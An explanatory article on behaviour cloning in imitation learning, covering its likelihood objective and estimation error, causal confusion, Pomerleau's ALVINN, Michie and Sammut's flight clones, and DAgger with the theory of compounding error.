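# Behaviour cloning: estimating a person's policy and decision features from limited demonstrations

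## What behaviour cloning estimates

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method that fits a model to a record of a person's decisions to predict what that person would do in a given situation. It belongs to imitation learning, a family of methods in which a machine learns a task from examples instead of from a written objective. Engineers train robot arms and self-driving cars this way, and companies that build chatbots use the same procedure under another name. The method is appealing because people can demonstrate many tasks that they cannot specify. Few people could write down how firmly to grip a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), though nearly everyone can pick one up.

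Behaviour cloning produces a policy that can perform a task, but the policy also estimates how a person would act, much as a poll estimates how an electorate would vote. Like a poll, the estimate has a margin of error, and it is also subject to some errors that polls don't have.

### The method

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, or a camera image plus the positions of a robot's joints. An *action* is what someone does next. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *demonstrator* is the person whose decisions are recorded, and a *demonstration* is one recorded sequence of states and actions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes a common way to collect demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot or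 simulated character by joystick or keyboard while the computer stores each state and the action the person chose in it.

Behaviour cloning then looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. It takes a model with adjustable numbers θ and chooses θ to maximise

Σ log π_θ(a|s)

where the sum runs over every recorded pair of state and action. The resulting policy is the *clone*. The logarithm is a convenience. If one treats the decisions as independent, the probability of the whole record is a product of many small numbers, and taking logs turns the product into a sum. Reverse the sign, divide by the number of pairs, and the same quantity is the *cross-entropy*: the average negative log-probability that the model gave to what the person did. Lower is better.

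The formula does not require the demonstrator to be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows an arbitrary demonstrator in its theory of the method. Most of its results do assume that the family of policies being searched contains the demonstrator's own policy, which is a strong assumption when the demonstrator is human.

Steering angles and joint movements are continuous, so the model has to output a probability density. A common choice is a bell curve of fixed width σ, centred on a predicted action μ(s). The log density of a recorded action a is a constant minus (a − μ(s))²/2σ², so maximising the sum of logs is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions. *Point Policy* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, uses this form. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the clone estimates the person's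 average action in each state. If a driver swerves 10 degrees left around an obstacle half the time and 10 degrees right the other half, the best-fitting clone steers straight at the obstacle.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to language models. A developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the log of that product is again a sum. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the loss is the one above. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) writes supervised fine-tuning out as behaviour cloning, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025)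 treats all next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

The demonstrator can also be a machine. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, cloned a large web-browsing agent into a small one, then had the large model rewrite the small one's failed attempts. The tokens for the corrected actions in those rewrites accounted for only a few percent of the loss. Most of the loss came from the surrounding reasoning text, where the large model's wording differed from the small one's.

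Zeng and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the objective, which is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the clone's. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When it is zero, the clone has exactly the demonstrator's probabilities. The cross-entropy is still above zero at that point, because its minimum is the entropy of the demonstrator's policy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator's actions are.

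### Twenty decisions, one decision, none

Suppose a cyclist records her rides to work, and the map has three junctions where she could turn left or right.

| Junction | Left turns | Right turns | Estimate of π(left) | Standard error | Estimate with one imaginary turn added each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal bridge | 14 | 6 | 0.70 | about 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Market square | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | meaningless | 0.33 |
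| Railway station | 0 | 0 | none | none | 0.50 |

With so few states, fitting the policy doesn't require a neural network. At the canal bridge, the sum of logs is 14 log p + 6 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a left turn. It peaks where 14/p equals 6/(1 − p), at p = 0.70. The clone's probability of a left turn is therefore the share of left turns in the demonstrations, 14 out of 20. The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* gives this result for discrete states in general.

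The standard error at the bridge is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10. A 95% Wilson interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.85, so twenty mornings are too few to rule out a 50/50 choice. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 would take about 2,100 mornings. These figures are optimistic because they treat the mornings as independent. If roadworks sent her left for a whole week, those five turns would be closer to one independent observation than to five.

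This problem is severe in robot recordings. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested several types of clone on a low-cost robot arm and set aside 25 demonstrations to check them. Those demonstrations contain 13,372 video frames, recorded at 30 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Cowling computes standard errors across demonstrations, not frames.

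At the market square the estimate is almost worthless. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd after one observation. A single right turn is compatible, at the 95% level, with any probability of turning right from 2.5% upwards. The clone also gives a left turn there a probability of zero, so the cross-entropy becomes infinite if she ever makes one. A standard repair is to add one imaginary turn in each direction before counting, as in the last column. The resulting 0.33 probability of a left turn looks sensible, but two of the three turns it is based on are imaginary.

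At the railway station the data give 0 divided by 0, so any estimate has to come from how the model generalises. In the textbook chapter's example, a simulated car must rock its way out of a valley. Ten expert runs covered only part of the grid of positions and speeds, and everywhere else the clone gave equal probability to accelerating left, accelerating right and coasting. A neural network would instead generalise from similar places. It might give the station about 0.70 because the station is busy, like the bridge, or nearly 0 because the station has a one-way street, like the market square.

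In most real applications, states rarely repeat. Camera images, for example, almost never do, so a clone that works from images estimates the person's policy by pooling states that the model represents as similar. The quality of the estimate depends on whether the person also treats those states as similar.

Even at the well-observed bridge, choices that look random may depend on something the designer left out of the state. Suppose the cyclist always turns left in dry weather and right in rain, and it rained on six of the twenty mornings. The estimate of 0.70 is then the correct frequency of left turns, but it hardly describes how she decides. A clone whose states include the weather could predict every turn. At best, a clone without it would be right 70% of the time and have a cross-entropy of 0.61 in natural logs, against 0.69 for a coin toss. More mornings would shrink the standard error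 but would not remove these limits.

### Prediction and rollout

Behaviour cloning trains a model only to predict the demonstrator's next action. Some people want these predictions, but others want a machine that does the job well or evidence of what the demonstrator was attending to.

Researchers check a clone's forecasts by *held-out prediction*. They keep some demonstrations out of training and measure how well the clone predicts the actions in them. This matters because a large model can memorise its training demonstrations. In Cowling's experiments, models trained on only 12 demonstrations fitted those demonstrations almost perfectly but had the lowest success rates on the robot.

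Researchers check performance with a *rollout*, a run in which the clone's own actions determine the states it meets next. Small mistakes can lead to unfamiliar states where the clone makes further mistakes, which is known as compounding error. Held-out prediction doesn't test for this, because every state comes from the demonstrator, who has already corrected any drift.

Cowling scored 82 saved models on the held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts in which the arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The type of clone with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96% of those 110 the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved eventually. But the recordings began with idle moments, when a clone that predicts "stay still" is nearly always right.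 Cutting those moments from the training data raised the success rate of matched models from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

One weakness of that comparison is that Cowling scored the types over different spans of future action, and errors grow with the span. But two types with the same span had nearly identical held-out errors after 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%. Held-out error therefore seems to carry information about skill once the arm is moving, but almost none about whether it will move.

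Driving shows a similar gap. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models with similar average prediction error, one of which crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker correlation between prediction error and simulated driving performance than earlier studies had reported. They give two reasons besides compounding error. First, nearly all recorded driving is uneventful, so an average hides the rare moments that matter. Second, the same size of error may mean a harmless lane change or a collision, depending on whether another car is in that lane.

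Good performance does not guarantee good prediction either. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a variant of cloning that ranks the demonstrations by result and trains only on the best. This may well produce a machine that performs better, but it gives a worse estimate of the demonstrator, who also produced the discarded runs. Similarly, a navigation program could get the cyclist to work every day without matching her choice at the canal bridge.

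### The person's features and the model's

A *feature* is an aspect of the situation that a decision depends on, and a *representation* is the full set of features that a person or a model uses. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of carrying a mug of coffee. A person doing this considers whether the movement is efficient, whether the mug is upright and how close it comes to the owner's belongings, and ignores most of the rest of the room. The paper uses φ_H for the person's representation, which reduces everything the person sees to the few features the decision depends on, and φ_R for the robot's. φ_R may be the raw camera image, a list of features that an engineer chose, or an internal code that a neural network learned.

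The demonstrator acts on features φ_H, and the clone acts on features φ_R. As Bobu and colleagues point out, imitation relies on the unstated assumption that φ_H can be recovered from φ_R. The cyclist's φ_H includes rain, so the assumption fails if φ_R contains only her position on the map. The clone's loss of accuracy gives some hint of this failure.

Unneeded features in a representation are harder to detect. Suppose the record omits the weather but includes the cyclist's clothes, and she wears a yellow jacket whenever it rains. A clone that relies on the jacket would predict every turn correctly in both training and held-out demonstrations, but would predict wrongly on the first dry day she wore it. Researchers call this causal confusion. High held-out accuracy shows only that φ_R contains something that correlates with the person's reasons *in these recordings*. To learn which feature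 she uses, one needs mornings with only the rain or only the jacket, or a direct comparison of φ_R with φ_H, for which Bobu and colleagues propose a formula.

The main alternative to cloning is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses a demonstrator's decisions to infer a reward function, a numerical statement of what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, and then computes a policy that pursues it. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two methods using a driver who crosses a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at one the driver never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might find that the driver prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which could be applied anywhere. But it requires a theory of how people's goals lead to their actions, for instance that they always choose the best option, or merely choose better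 options more often. Even with such a theory, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that assigns zero to everything. Cloning needs no such theory, and it copies people's errors along with the rest of their actions. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) criticises the standard loss because it trains robots to be clumsy when the human demonstrations are clumsy. That is a defect for someone building a robot, but mostly what someone estimating a person's policy wants, since the person's mistakes are part of the policy.

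## Cloning a driver and a pilot, 1989 to 1992

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a small neural network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). It steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van with computers on board. ALVINN is a founding example of behaviour cloning, although its first version did not imitate a human driver.

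Pomerleau (1989) trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road scenes. A program drew each scene from nearly 200 settings, such as the width of the road and the direction of the shadows. The program also set the van's position on the road, so it could calculate the correct answer, the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road a little further on. Pomerleau used artificial scenes because collecting real images in enough different conditions looked impractical. Within two years he had replaced them with examples from a human driver.

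| | 1989 version | Version trained on a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera image, laser range image and road brightness (1,217 numbers) | One camera image of 30 × 32 pixels (960 numbers) |
| Hidden units | 29 | 5 |
| Steering outputs | 45 | 30 |
| Source of the steering labels | Calculation from the simulated road | The driver's steering, plus corrected copies |
| Preparation | About 6 hours to draw the scenes, 45 minutes to train | About 5 minutes of driving at 4 mph |
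| Speed on the road | 0.5 metres per second, later 1.8 | Up to 20 mph (about 9 metres per second), the van's limit |

Each steering output stands for one direction, from sharp left to sharp right. In the later version, the training target was a hill of activation centred on the driver's direction, with the value exp(−d²/10) for an output d places away. The computer steered in the direction given by the centre of mass of the hill around the most active output. Pomerleau chose this format because similar road images then need only slightly different outputs. It can also avoid the averaging that occurs when a network predicts a single angle. If a driver swerves sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle, the thirty outputs can in principle form two hills, and the van would follow the taller one.

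### Why good driving contains no recoveries

A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so a recording of competent driving has almost no scenes in which the van is off-centre and has to get back. The network needs those scenes because its own small errors will take the van off-centre. The difference between the states in the demonstrations and the states in rollouts is called *distribution shift*, and it allows errors to compound. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes this problem and a second one. On a long straight stretch, the network trains on hundreds of similar images in a row, loses what it had learned about curves, and learns to go straight ahead even where the road curves.

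His remedy ran as a loop while the person drove:

1. The computer takes one camera image and the driver's steering direction at that moment.
2. It makes 14 altered copies of the image, each showing the road as it would look from a different position. Pixels near the van move further than distant ones, which keeps the perspective right.
3. It works out a new steering label for each copy. The rule is to head for the point that the driver was steering towards, a fixed distance ahead, from the new position.
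4. The 15 examples replace 15 older ones in a stored set of 200.
5. The network trains once on all 200, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the driver is going straight and the fixed distance is 20 metres. One copy shows the road as if the van were a metre too far to the right. The target point is now 20 metres ahead and one metre to the left, and the arc that reaches it has a radius of (20² + 1²)/(2 × 1), or about 200 metres. The label for this copy is therefore a gentle left turn, which the driver never made.

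The details differ between two of Pomerleau's papers. *Efficient Training* describes seven copies to each side, shifted in steps of 25 centimetres. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of the view by up to 6 degrees, so that the network would learn to correct a van pointing the wrong way.

The 1990 and 1991 rules for discarding stored examples also differ. The 1990 rule discards the examples whose steering is most similar to that of the new ones, so new examples from a straight stretch replace old ones from straight stretches, and those from curves are kept. The 1991 rule discards the ten examples that the network already predicts best, plus five at random. The random discards help remove the driver's mistakes. If the driver briefly steers the wrong way, the network never learns to fit that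 example, so the error on it stays high, and a rule that discarded only well-predicted examples would keep it indefinitely.

About 50 rounds of the loop were enough, so the network learned from roughly 50 recorded steering decisions, one every six seconds, which the altered copies turned into about 750 examples. Networks trained separately for each setting then drove on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

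However, ALVINN only partly estimates the driver's policy, because fourteen of every fifteen steering labels came from Pomerleau's geometry. A driver who has drifted might ease back over a hundred metres or jerk the wheel, but the clone would recover the same way whichever driver had trained it.

The network also learned its own features. Its hidden units came to detect the painted lines on the lined highway and the road's edges on single-lane roads. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side, the network drove well in the direction it had trained in but swerved from side to side when driving the other way. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had been relying mostly on the ditch, which was now on the left, so this was the same kind of causal confusion as in the example of the cyclist's yellow jacket.

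### Learning to fly

Finding the ditch required analysing the network's internal weights. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wanted clones that people could read directly. He and three other researchers made the best-known early attempt, *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), which cloned people flying a simulated aircraft.

*Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes how three people each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator, using a mouse as the control stick. The simulator logged twenty quantities, including airspeed, altitude, compass heading and the angle of the wings, but only when the pilot changed a control. A flight produced up to 1,000 such events, and the whole data set had about 90,000.

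The researchers divided the route into seven stages:

- take off and climb to 2,000 feet
- level out and fly to a set distance
- turn right
- turn left, back towards the runway
- line up with the runway
- descend
- land

For each stage they trained four *decision trees*, one each for the elevators (which tilt the nose up or down), the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the recorded quantities, such as whether the airspeed is above zero, with an action at the end of each branch. A complete autopilot had 28 trees.

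Each pilot got a separate autopilot because the pilots flew differently. For example, a pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle or by repeatedly adjusting the elevators. A tree trained on both habits would not describe how any real pilot flies. Urbančič and Bratko's 1995 review of the field, *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* ("Behavioural cloning with machine learning methods"), reports that every group, including those working on other tasks, advised against combining data from different operators.

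Reaction time was harder to deal with. A pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden, but often prepares the response in advance, so nobody can tell from the log which earlier moment prompted an action. The researchers paired each action with the state a fixed time before it, and gave the autopilot the same delay. Urbančič and Bratko found that the choice of delay strongly affected whether cloning worked, and that the right delay varied between people, and even between situations for the same person. They knew of no better way to choose it than systematic trial and error.

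The clones could fly the whole route, including the landing, and flew very smoothly. But a hand-written program determined when each stage had ended, so the trees did not have to predict the pilot's next goal.

### Where the name comes from

Pomerleau wrote of a network that imitates a driver, but the phrase "behavioural cloning" came from Michie. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, traces it to Michie's 1993 chapter, *Knowledge, Learning and Machine Intelligence*, whose abstract puts the word "clones" in quotation marks. The phrase may be a few years older, because Urbančič and Bratko, who credit Michie with both the method and the name, cite the 1993 chapter together with one from 1990 by Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie. The 1990 chapter is about balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Sammut calls it the first demonstration of behavioural cloning. But the practice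 goes back at least to the 1960s, when Michie and a colleague, R. A. Chambers, trained a program on a person's pole-balancing.

### Reading the trees

Sammut prints the elevator rule for one pilot's take-off. The rule is to hold the pitch level if the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and otherwise to pull back hard on the stick, provided the aircraft is moving. It is easy to follow and uses two of the twenty logged quantities, pitch and airspeed. The pilot was not aiming for 4 degrees, though the rule is easy to misread that way. Because of the built-in delay, the nose keeps rising after it passes the threshold and usually reaches about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot achieved.

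In the printed rules for the left turn, one tree banks the aircraft left until it reaches a certain compass heading, as long as the bank is no more than 8 degrees. The other raises the nose when the bank passes 2 degrees, and raises it more beyond 10. The trees are not connected, but together they produce a coordinated turn because the first causes the bank that triggers the second. The original trees for this stage were too complicated to follow, so the researchers cut away branches until the rules were readable. The printed rules are therefore a simplified account of the clone, which is itself an estimate of the pilot, so they reveal less about how people fly than they appear to.

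Some trees were too long to read. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reports that the take-off rules took up 221 lines of program code, from 1,804 examples, and the landing rules 8,542 lines, from 8,428 examples. Counting lines of code exaggerates the size of a tree, by a factor of less than two according to Bain and Sammut, but even half of 8,542 lines is too long to be a useful summary of 8,428 decisions.

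Sammut says that the rules do not always match human intuition. A pilot who is too low knows that the aircraft needs to climb and then picks a way of climbing, whereas the trees map instrument readings directly to control settings, without an intermediate goal. Urbančič and Bratko thought that comparing a clone with the operator's own instructions was among the most important and most neglected tasks in the field.

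Bratko describes a pole-balancing experiment in which eight students learned to control a simulated pole and cart while seeing only four moving bars, without knowing what the bars stood for. Two who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write down their skill as a program, but none of their programs worked. They explained that some of their decisions were reflexes, and that they had paid attention to how long a bar had been moving in one direction, which their programs could not use.

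One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later cloned himself from two ten-second recordings. The clone balanced the pole, but it reversed its push about five times as often as he did, and its rules were weighted sums of four exact numbers, which nobody calculates while balancing a pole. In the terms of the previous section, φ_R was good enough for the task but matched φ_H poorly.

Bratko then reduced the recordings to whether each quantity was positive, negative or zero, and added the direction of the previous push. The new tree contained a strategy that a person could plausibly follow, which was to keep pushing the same way until the leaning pole had swung back to nearly upright. The tree did not specify exactly when to switch direction, but it still seems a better guide to Zalar's skill than the clone that could do the task.

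### Small changes

The flight clones performed poorly if they started from a different position or were disturbed during the flight. Urbančič and Bratko say that even a slightly different starting state can be a serious problem for a clone. They suggest this is because the examples cover too few situations and, more importantly in their view, because the clones do not represent the operator's goals.

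The first explanation is the same problem Pomerleau had. A pilot in calm air who has reached the right altitude and heading has nothing more to do, so the log contains few corrections. Sammut reports that in 1994 a researcher named Arentz added random disturbances, such as turbulence, to the simulator while people flew. The resulting clones were much more robust. Turbulence makes the demonstrator perform the recoveries, which ALVINN's altered images did not, so the recoveries are evidence about the person as well as useful training data. Pomerleau probably could not have added such disturbances safely on a public highway.

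Bain and Sammut addressed the missing goals by learning one set of rules for the pilot's goals and another for the effects of the controls. This cut the take-off rules from 221 lines to 65 and the flights used from thirty to one, but their clone could not yet land. In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), Isaac and Sammut also separated goals from control skill, and reused their clone's learned manoeuvres on a route that also included new ones.

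### Steadier than the demonstrator

The smoothness of the flight clones was an example of what Michie called the clean-up effect, in which a clone performs more consistently than the person it learned from. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (1994), Michie and Camacho reported the effect in a simulated F-16 fighter, which the clone controlled more tightly than the human pilot had. Bratko is more cautious, saying that the effect has occurred occasionally in every task studied.

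In 1969, Chambers and Michie explained why a program can outperform the person it imitates, in a passage Michie quotes in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995). A person's choices vary even when the situation is the same, and one wrong move can be fatal. The program always takes the action the person chose most often in that situation. If a pilot makes the right correction four times out of five, and the choices are independent, the chance of ten right corrections in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while the clone makes all ten correctly.

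If a pilot takes one action 80% of the time in a given state, a clone that always chooses that action predicts the pilot correctly 80% of the time, and no other guess does better. But the clone's policy is a wrong estimate of π(a|s), because it gives the action a probability of 1 instead of 0.8. Such a clone therefore drops the pilot's occasional slips and always makes any mistake that the pilot makes most of the time.

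Being steadier than the expert can lower a clone's score. Michie describes a pole-balancing program that awards points mainly for crossing the middle of the track. A clone trained on an expert's runs stayed near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more accurately, but it scored poorly. The expert's small errors, and the pushes that corrected them, had carried the cart back and forth across the middle, and the clone made too few errors to get across.

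## Kart racing and the dispute over compounding error

ALVINN and the flight clones went wrong when they drifted into states that their demonstrators had never visited. Two decades after ALVINN, at the university where it was built, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a clone's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task. Later that year, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* a remedy called DAgger, which is still in use. Theorists have since proved both that the length of the task need not matter at all and that mistakes can grow exponentially with it, two results that seem to conflict.

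### Falling off the track

Super Tux Kart is a racing game similar to Mario Kart. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart with a joystick around Star Track, a track floating in space that a kart can fall off at any point. The kart moved at a fixed speed, so steering was the only decision. Five times a second, the clone computed its steering as a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values in the screen image, shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels. One lap gave about 1,000 state-action pairs. After each fall the kart restarted from the middle of the track, and the researchers counted falls per lap.

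Plain behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps. The laps were similar and, like Pomerleau's drives, contained few recoveries. SMILe, a remedy from the earlier paper, gradually replaces the demonstrator with a random mixture of clones. Its policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 laps of data. The DAgger clone almost never fell after 5 laps of data and never fell after 15.

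The demonstrator in the second game, Super Mario Bros., was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any button press. The clone chose among four buttons using 27,152 yes-or-no features, which described the area around Mario, the last few frames and its own recent actions. The score was the distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Extra demonstrations did not help in this game either. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of Mario pressed up against one, and the clone often got stuck in that position. With DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 units on average.

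### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Let T be the number of steps in the task, called its *horizon*, and suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the demonstrator *in the states the demonstrator visits*. Held-out prediction measures ε.

Until its first wrong action, the clone is in the same states as the demonstrator would be, so the measured error rate applies. The chance that the first wrong action comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate at that step. After that the clone may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and in the worst case each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps costs 1. The expected extra cost is at most

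Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T × Tε = εT²

With an error probability of ε = 0.01 per step, a clone can lose very different amounts of a run of T = 100 steps, or 20 seconds of kart driving. If one mistake ruins that step and every later one, the clone is still on course after t steps with probability 0.99^t. It then loses about 37 steps on average, which is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t from t = 1 to 100. If the clone corrects each mistake immediately, it loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

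| Steps (T) | Steps lost if each mistake is put right at once | Steps lost if one mistake ruins the rest | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

The bound in the last column is useless once it exceeds the number of steps. For short tasks or small error rates, the true loss in this example is about half of εT², so it grows quadratically with the number of steps. The clone would need an error rate of about one in 5,000 to lose only one step in 100 when mistakes are irreversible.

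Mistakes can also cancel. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence using its own previous prediction as input. The formula in that example matches the case where a wrong prediction makes all later ones wrong until a second error flips them back. With the same ε and T, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

In most tasks, errors do less damage than this. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. They prove that the clone's extra cost is at most uTε, provided that ε is the error rate in the states the clone itself reaches. A good driver can bring a slightly drifting kart back within a few steps, so u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If no recovery is possible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

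### DAgger

To get a low error rate in its own states, a clone needs training data from them. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the data in a loop:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a clone on the recording.
2. Let the clone act, and store the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone on everything.
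5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the clone that performs best in validation.

The clone's actions determine the course of the run, and the demonstrator's answers serve only as labels. Pomerleau altered images for a similar purpose and used geometry to calculate the labels.

In an optional variant, the demonstrator makes some of the decisions during the early runs. When the planner made half of Mario's decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on, the average distance rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, early clones fill the data with scenes of Mario stuck in one place.

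The guarantee comes from the theory of repeated games. In each round the learner commits to a policy and then finds out how often it was wrong in the states it reached. For suitable loss functions, retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* strategy, meaning that its average error over many rounds approaches ε_N, the error of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. At least one of the clones must do at least as well as the average. Its error is measured in the states it reaches, so the uTε bound applies and limits its extra cost to at most uTε_N plus a constant.

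This requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the basic theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds. The kart needed 15 rounds for laps of 1,000 steps, so the theory seems to greatly overestimate the number needed. But the guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because ε_N is small only if a single policy can match the demonstrator's answers in all the states collected.

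DAgger helps less when a clone's outputs barely affect its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained a model to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A model that ignored the previous letter scored 82%, so a wrong guess could do only limited harm.

### The price of asking

Fifteen laps at 1,000 labels each require 15,000 steering decisions, which take about 50 minutes to label at five a second. That is tolerable for a game, but on a real road, step 2 would have a partly trained clone drive the car. The demonstrator must also be available between rounds of training, but developers often have only the finished recordings, as Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*.

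The labels may be unreliable. Someone labelling a kart run moves a joystick that has no effect on the kart. Normally a driver turns a little, watches the kart respond and eases off. Without that response, the driver may keep turning, and DAgger would record the exaggerated turn as correct. People may also base an action partly on their previous one, as Zalar seems to have done when balancing his pole. In a DAgger run the clone took the previous action, so a demonstrator with this habit would have to choose an action for a situation they would not have created. The Mario planner had no such difficulty because it could calculate the best action from any position.

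HG-DAgger, a later variant of DAgger, lets the person watch the robot and take over the controls when it is going wrong, so the computer learns from actions the person actually carried out. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses HG-DAgger in its experiments and describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding error.

DAgger is attractive for estimating a person's policy because it fills in states that the person never visits. The cyclist in the earlier example had no recorded turns at the railway station, but a researcher could ask her which way she would go there. Her answer would be useful, but weaker evidence than her observed turns on twenty mornings at the junction.

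### A bound without the horizon

The quadratic bound was a strong reason to prefer DAgger to plain cloning. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that this reason does not apply under certain conditions.

A simple version of their argument starts with a deterministic demonstrator, one who always does the same thing in the same state. The designer has a list of candidate policies, also deterministic, that includes the demonstrator's own. If a candidate departs from the demonstrator in a fraction p of runs, the chance that it reproduces all of n demonstrations is (1 − p)^n. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, there is less than a 5% chance that any candidate with p above 1.7% reproduces them all. A clone that does so therefore very likely departs from the demonstrator in at most 1.7% of runs. Even if each of those runs lost all 100 steps, the average loss would be at most 1.7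 steps.

The 1.7% doesn't depend on the length of the task. In the earlier example, a clone with ε = 0.01 made at least one error in 63% of its 100-step runs. A handful of demonstrations would have been enough to rule it out, and a better candidate was available. The εT² bound is still correct, but it takes ε as given. Longer demonstrations offer more chances to rule out a bad candidate, so under these conditions the ε of the clone selected by training gets smaller as T grows.

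Foster and colleagues extend this to policies that give probabilities. If the clone minimises log loss, which is cross-entropy under another name, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D²_H(P_clone, P_demonstrator) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

- P_clone and P_demonstrator are the probability distributions over complete runs, with every state and action from start to finish.
- D²_H is the squared Hellinger distance between them. For each possible run, take the square root of its probability under each distribution, subtract one from the other and square the result, then add up over all runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no runs in common.
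- Π is the set of candidate policies, and |Π| is the number of them.
- n is the number of demonstrations, each of them a complete run.
- δ is the allowed chance that the demonstrations were unrepresentative and the bound fails.

The log loss of a run is the sum of the losses at its steps, and the environment responds to a given action in the same way for every candidate policy. Minimising log loss over single steps therefore selects the policy that makes the complete runs most probable. The theorem treats each run as one observation.

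For a deterministic demonstrator, the clone's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most 4R × D²_H, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The key step in the proof is that the clone and the demonstrator are in the same states until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same on the clone's runs as on the demonstrator's, so distribution shift does not increase it.

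The horizon can still have an effect through R, the number of candidate policies or the demonstrator's variability. The table shows how many demonstrations are needed to keep the total loss below a fixed number of points.

| Demonstrator | Policy | Reward | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Shared across steps | Fixed total, such as pass or fail | No growth with T |
| Deterministic | Shared across steps | Up to one point per step | Proportional to T |
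| Deterministic | Separate for each step | Up to one point per step | Proportional to T² |
| Variable | Shared across steps | Up to one point per step | Up to T² |

Nearly all practical clones use one network for every step. Foster and colleagues prove that in this case no method can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of policies, even if it can query the demonstrator as DAgger does. DAgger still has an advantage when each step has its own policy and mistakes are recoverable.

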